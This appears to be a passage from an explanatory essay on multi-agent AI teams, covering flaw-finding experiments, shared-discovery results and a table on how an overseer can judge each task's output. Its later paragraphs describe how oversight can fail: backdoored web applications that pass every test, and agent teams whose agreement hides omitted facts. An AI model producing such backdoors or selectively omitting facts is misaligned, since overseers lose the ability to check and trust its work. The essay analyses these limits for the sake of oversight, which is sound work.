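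Teams of agents did better at finding security flaws in software, where one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. Forty-five agents with a shared forum chose where to look in 15 programs, checked one another's findings and found 266 flaws. In a second search, each agent examined a fixed part of the code, and together they found 21 flaws with about a quarter as many tokens. In the parts of the code that both searches covered, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each missed flaws that the other found. An overseer who relies on a single way of dividing a search should expect to miss some too.

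Park, Kontonis and colleagues tested when agents benefit from sharing discoveries in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). Their agents had no set roles and communicated by putting files in a shared folder. On a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately. In another task, four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, while the best known human-written program takes 2,461 bytes. Each agent could immediately measure whether a shared idea made the program smaller.

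Park and colleagues add that agents may do better working independently when there is no clear measure of progress. This fits the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, since agents without such a measure can adopt a wrong idea as readily as a right one. For a question like whether the tram line is worth building, it may therefore be safer to have separate groups compare their conclusions at the end than to have one group talk throughout.

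### Finishing the work and judging it

Several of these methods help a team finish its work without helping anyone else judge it. The table shows what an overseer would have to do for each kind of task.

| Task | How agents could find mistakes | How an overseer can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | By voting on each move | Run a program that replays the moves |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | By submitting each proof to Lean | Read the one-line statement and have Lean check the rest |
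| Web applications | By testing the parts and the finished application | Run tests, which may miss hidden faults |
| Choosing between two options with scattered facts | By getting every member to share what it knows | Collect all the facts herself |
| Fantasy game | By playing it, though with poor taste | Play it |

The overseer is in the best position with Fermat's Last Theorem. She doesn't have to read 13 million lines, trust any agent or understand modern number theory, but she does have to know that the one line at the top states what she means. This is easy for a statement about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that a tram plan has no hidden costs. An overseer who tried might leave out the cost she should worry about.

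The finished proof also explains very little. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so Anthropic removed them before publishing the proof. According to its documentation, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can do without an explanation, but an official who has to decide between two routes for a tram line needs to see reasons she can question.

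Tests of a web application can also miss a backdoor. Vals AI's teams earned points when an application met its specification. An application with a backdoor that opens only for an attacker would still pass every such test, so a team that raises the score from 77.6% to 84.9% gives the overseer no extra protection against backdoors.

A team's agreement can even mislead her. If four agents discuss two contractors and all choose the first, their conversation may look like careful deliberation because the facts that favored the second never came up. She would have to read what each agent knew, instead of what they told one another, to notice the omission.

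As models improve, developers may also have less reason to split tasks to get them done, even where splitting would help oversight. Opus 5.5 gained nothing measurable from a team when it built web applications, and a model that can hold a whole novel in memory doesn't need to summarize it section by section. If this continues, overseers will have to judge work that arrives in one piece, and they will still have limited time to read it.
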